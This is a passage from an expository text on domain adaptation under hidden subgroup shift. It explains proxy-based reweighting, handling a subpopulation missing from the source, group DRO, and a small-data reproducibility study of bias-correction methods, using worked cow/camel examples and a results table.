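The analyst can compute the left-hand side from source data. Its eigenvalues are the label probabilities in the hidden groups, and its eigenvectors give the distribution of the proxy in each group. From these, the analyst can work out how the features and label are distributed within each group.

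The target inputs then reveal the new group shares, in the same way that they reveal class shares under label shift. The target relation is

Q(Y=1 | x) = Σ_u P(Y=1 | x,u) Q(u | x).

This sum is the same however the hidden groups are labeled, so it doesn't matter that the eigenvalues don't determine which group is which. In an exponential tilt, however, label switching reverses the predictions.

The argument requires the analyst to know the number of hidden groups. The features and the proxy must distinguish all of them, and the groups must differ in their label probabilities at a given concept value. The analyst must also justify the choice of concept and proxy from knowledge of how the data arose. If postcode affected the diagnosis in some other way, for example through access to doctors, the calculation could give the wrong groups.

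In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024), Tsai and colleagues avoid reconstructing the hidden groups. One version of their method uses several labelled source populations with different group shares. It fits a function g(w,x) whose average over the proxy W, among examples with input x, equals the average label at x in every source. If the sources differ enough and the proxy is informative enough, the same equality holds for other mixtures of the groups. The analyst can then predict the label at x by averaging g(W,x) over target examples with input x, so the proxy must be recorded in the target too. In their experiments, this approach outperformed methods that reconstruct the hidden groups.

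### When the source lacks a whole cell

If the source in the four-cell example contained no cows on sand, no reweighting could represent the cows on sand in the target. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, show that the analyst may still be able to recognise them by ruling out camels on sand, which the source does contain.

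Ying and colleagues assume group-label shift. On grass, where both animals occur in the source, the analyst can estimate the weights as before. Their method maximises the same likelihood as expectation-maximisation, but with only one unknown proportion.

On sand, every source picture shows a camel. Removing the cows on sand from the original source leaves camels on sand with a share of 0.4/0.9 = 0.444, so their weight is w_0 = 0.1/0.444 = 0.225. Write r(x) = q(x)/p(x) for the input ratio. Among target pictures like x, a fraction w_0/r(x) show camels, so the rest must show cows:

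Q(Y=1 | x) = 1 − w_0/r(x).

A source-versus-target classifier fitted to the sand pictures gives r(x). For a measurement of 0, typical of cows, r is 2.30 and the probability of a cow is 90%. For a measurement of 3, typical of camels, r is 0.444 and the probability of a cow is 49%.

But the analyst doesn't know w_0. It can't be larger than the smallest value of r(x) on sand, because the formula would then give a negative probability. Any smaller value is possible, since some of the target pictures that look like camels could show cows. In the example, the analyst can therefore conclude from the inputs only that at least 75% of the target's sand pictures contain cows.

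Ying and colleagues resolve this with an anchor set, which here is a region where camels on sand occur but cows on sand never do, so r(x) equals w_0. The bell curves in the example never reach zero, so there is no exact anchor set, but at a measurement of 7 the ratio is 0.236. Using that value for w_0 gives a cow share of 74% on sand, close to the true 75%. With real data, the analyst can't check the anchor assumption against source labels, because no source picture shows a cow on sand. The analyst could, however, use labelled source data to disprove the anchor assumption that Maity and colleagues make.

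Ying and colleagues' algorithm estimates only the proportions on the background where both classes occur, and their main theorem covers only those estimates. Their identifiability lemma assumes that the missing cell's target share is known if it isn't zero. Applying the formula therefore requires a separate estimate of w_0, such as the smallest value of r(x) that the analyst can estimate reliably.

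They tested the approach on Waterbirds by putting all 1,832 images of waterbirds on water in the target. They divided the other three groups between source and target in varying proportions and repeated each split 50 times. In most settings, the approach was more accurate than the unadjusted source classifier and a label-shift correction that ignored the background. Its advantage was clearest when the source kept 70% of the landbirds on water, the only source images with a water background. When one of the two groups on land became very small in either population, the approach could do worse than both alternatives, because the data were then close to missing another group.

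Ying and colleagues' method doesn't cover a target with an entirely new background, such as sky. The source would contain neither kind of bird against that background, so the analyst couldn't identify one by ruling out the other.

### Preparing for the worst group

Some methods aim for a low error rate in the worst group instead of estimating the target. If a classifier has error rate L_g in group g, its error rate in a target with group shares β_g is Σ β_g L_g, which can't exceed the largest L_g. The classifier therefore does at least as well on any mixture of the same groups as it does in its worst group.

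Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, tries to minimise the largest group loss. During training, it increases the weights of groups with high losses. Like importance weighting, this can fail when a large network memorises every training image, because no group then has a high training loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong regularisation and early stopping.

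In the four-cell example, the rule with the highest guaranteed accuracy predicts "cow" whenever the measurement is below 1.5, on both backgrounds. It is right for 77.3% of the examples in every cell, so its accuracy would be 77.3% in any target made up of these cells. Posterior correction with the right weights reaches 85% in the example's target, so ignoring the target inputs lowers accuracy by almost eight percentage points here. That loss can be acceptable when the analyst has little confidence in the weights, since a correction based on badly wrong weights could be less than 77.3% accurate.

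Balanced retraining is a simpler method. One version, deep feature reweighting, refits a network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. This amounts to importance weighting for an imagined target population in which all groups are equally common. It minimises the average loss over the groups, so it doesn't directly limit the loss in the worst-performing group.

Group DRO needs group labels for all the training and validation data, and deep feature reweighting needs them for the examples used to refit the last layer. Both also need examples from every group, so neither solves the problem of a group missing from the source.

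Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested these methods with very little data. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each minority group, and the validation sets had two per minority group. They corrected networks that had already learned a spurious correlation, such as one between the colour of a tissue sample and cancer. The table shows their results with the true group labels, averaged over nine versions of five data sets.

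| Method | Average accuracy over groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage in this test. Its inventors recommend refitting the last layer on held-out images, but Delzer and Bender reused training images, which the networks usually classified perfectly already, so there was little to learn. On a set of ovarian follicle images with 93 refitting examples per group, the method raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to networks that were already trained, although developers normally use it from the start. The results are therefore better evidence of how hard the problem is with eight examples per group than of how these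 methods perform with hundreds.

Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the group labels by clustering images according to which parts of them influenced the network's decision. This method gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, often after extensive manual tuning. In one set of faces, it assigned 30 images to a minority group, but only 20% of them belonged there. On the five usable versions, deep feature reweighting improved average group accuracy by 2.0 points with inferred labels, compared with 5.9 with true labels. Group DRO averaged 70.2% with inferred labels and 71.0% with true labels. Small differences between these results are unreliable because there were only two validation images per minority group.

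Counterfactual knowledge distillation needs no group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and an expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the network was relying on an irrelevant feature, and the altered image joins the training set with its original label. For example, if the network classifies a cow as a camel once the grass behind it becomes sand, the method adds a picture of a cow on sand. It can therefore create examples of a group missing from the source, and Bender and colleagues found in earlier work that it reduced bias even when the minority groups were empty.

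However, the method requires an image generator that can make realistic changes and an expert to judge the results. Delzer and Bender replaced the expert with a network trained on balanced data, which an analyst with a missing cell wouldn't have. Bender also helped to develop the method, so other researchers still need to confirm its lead in this comparison.
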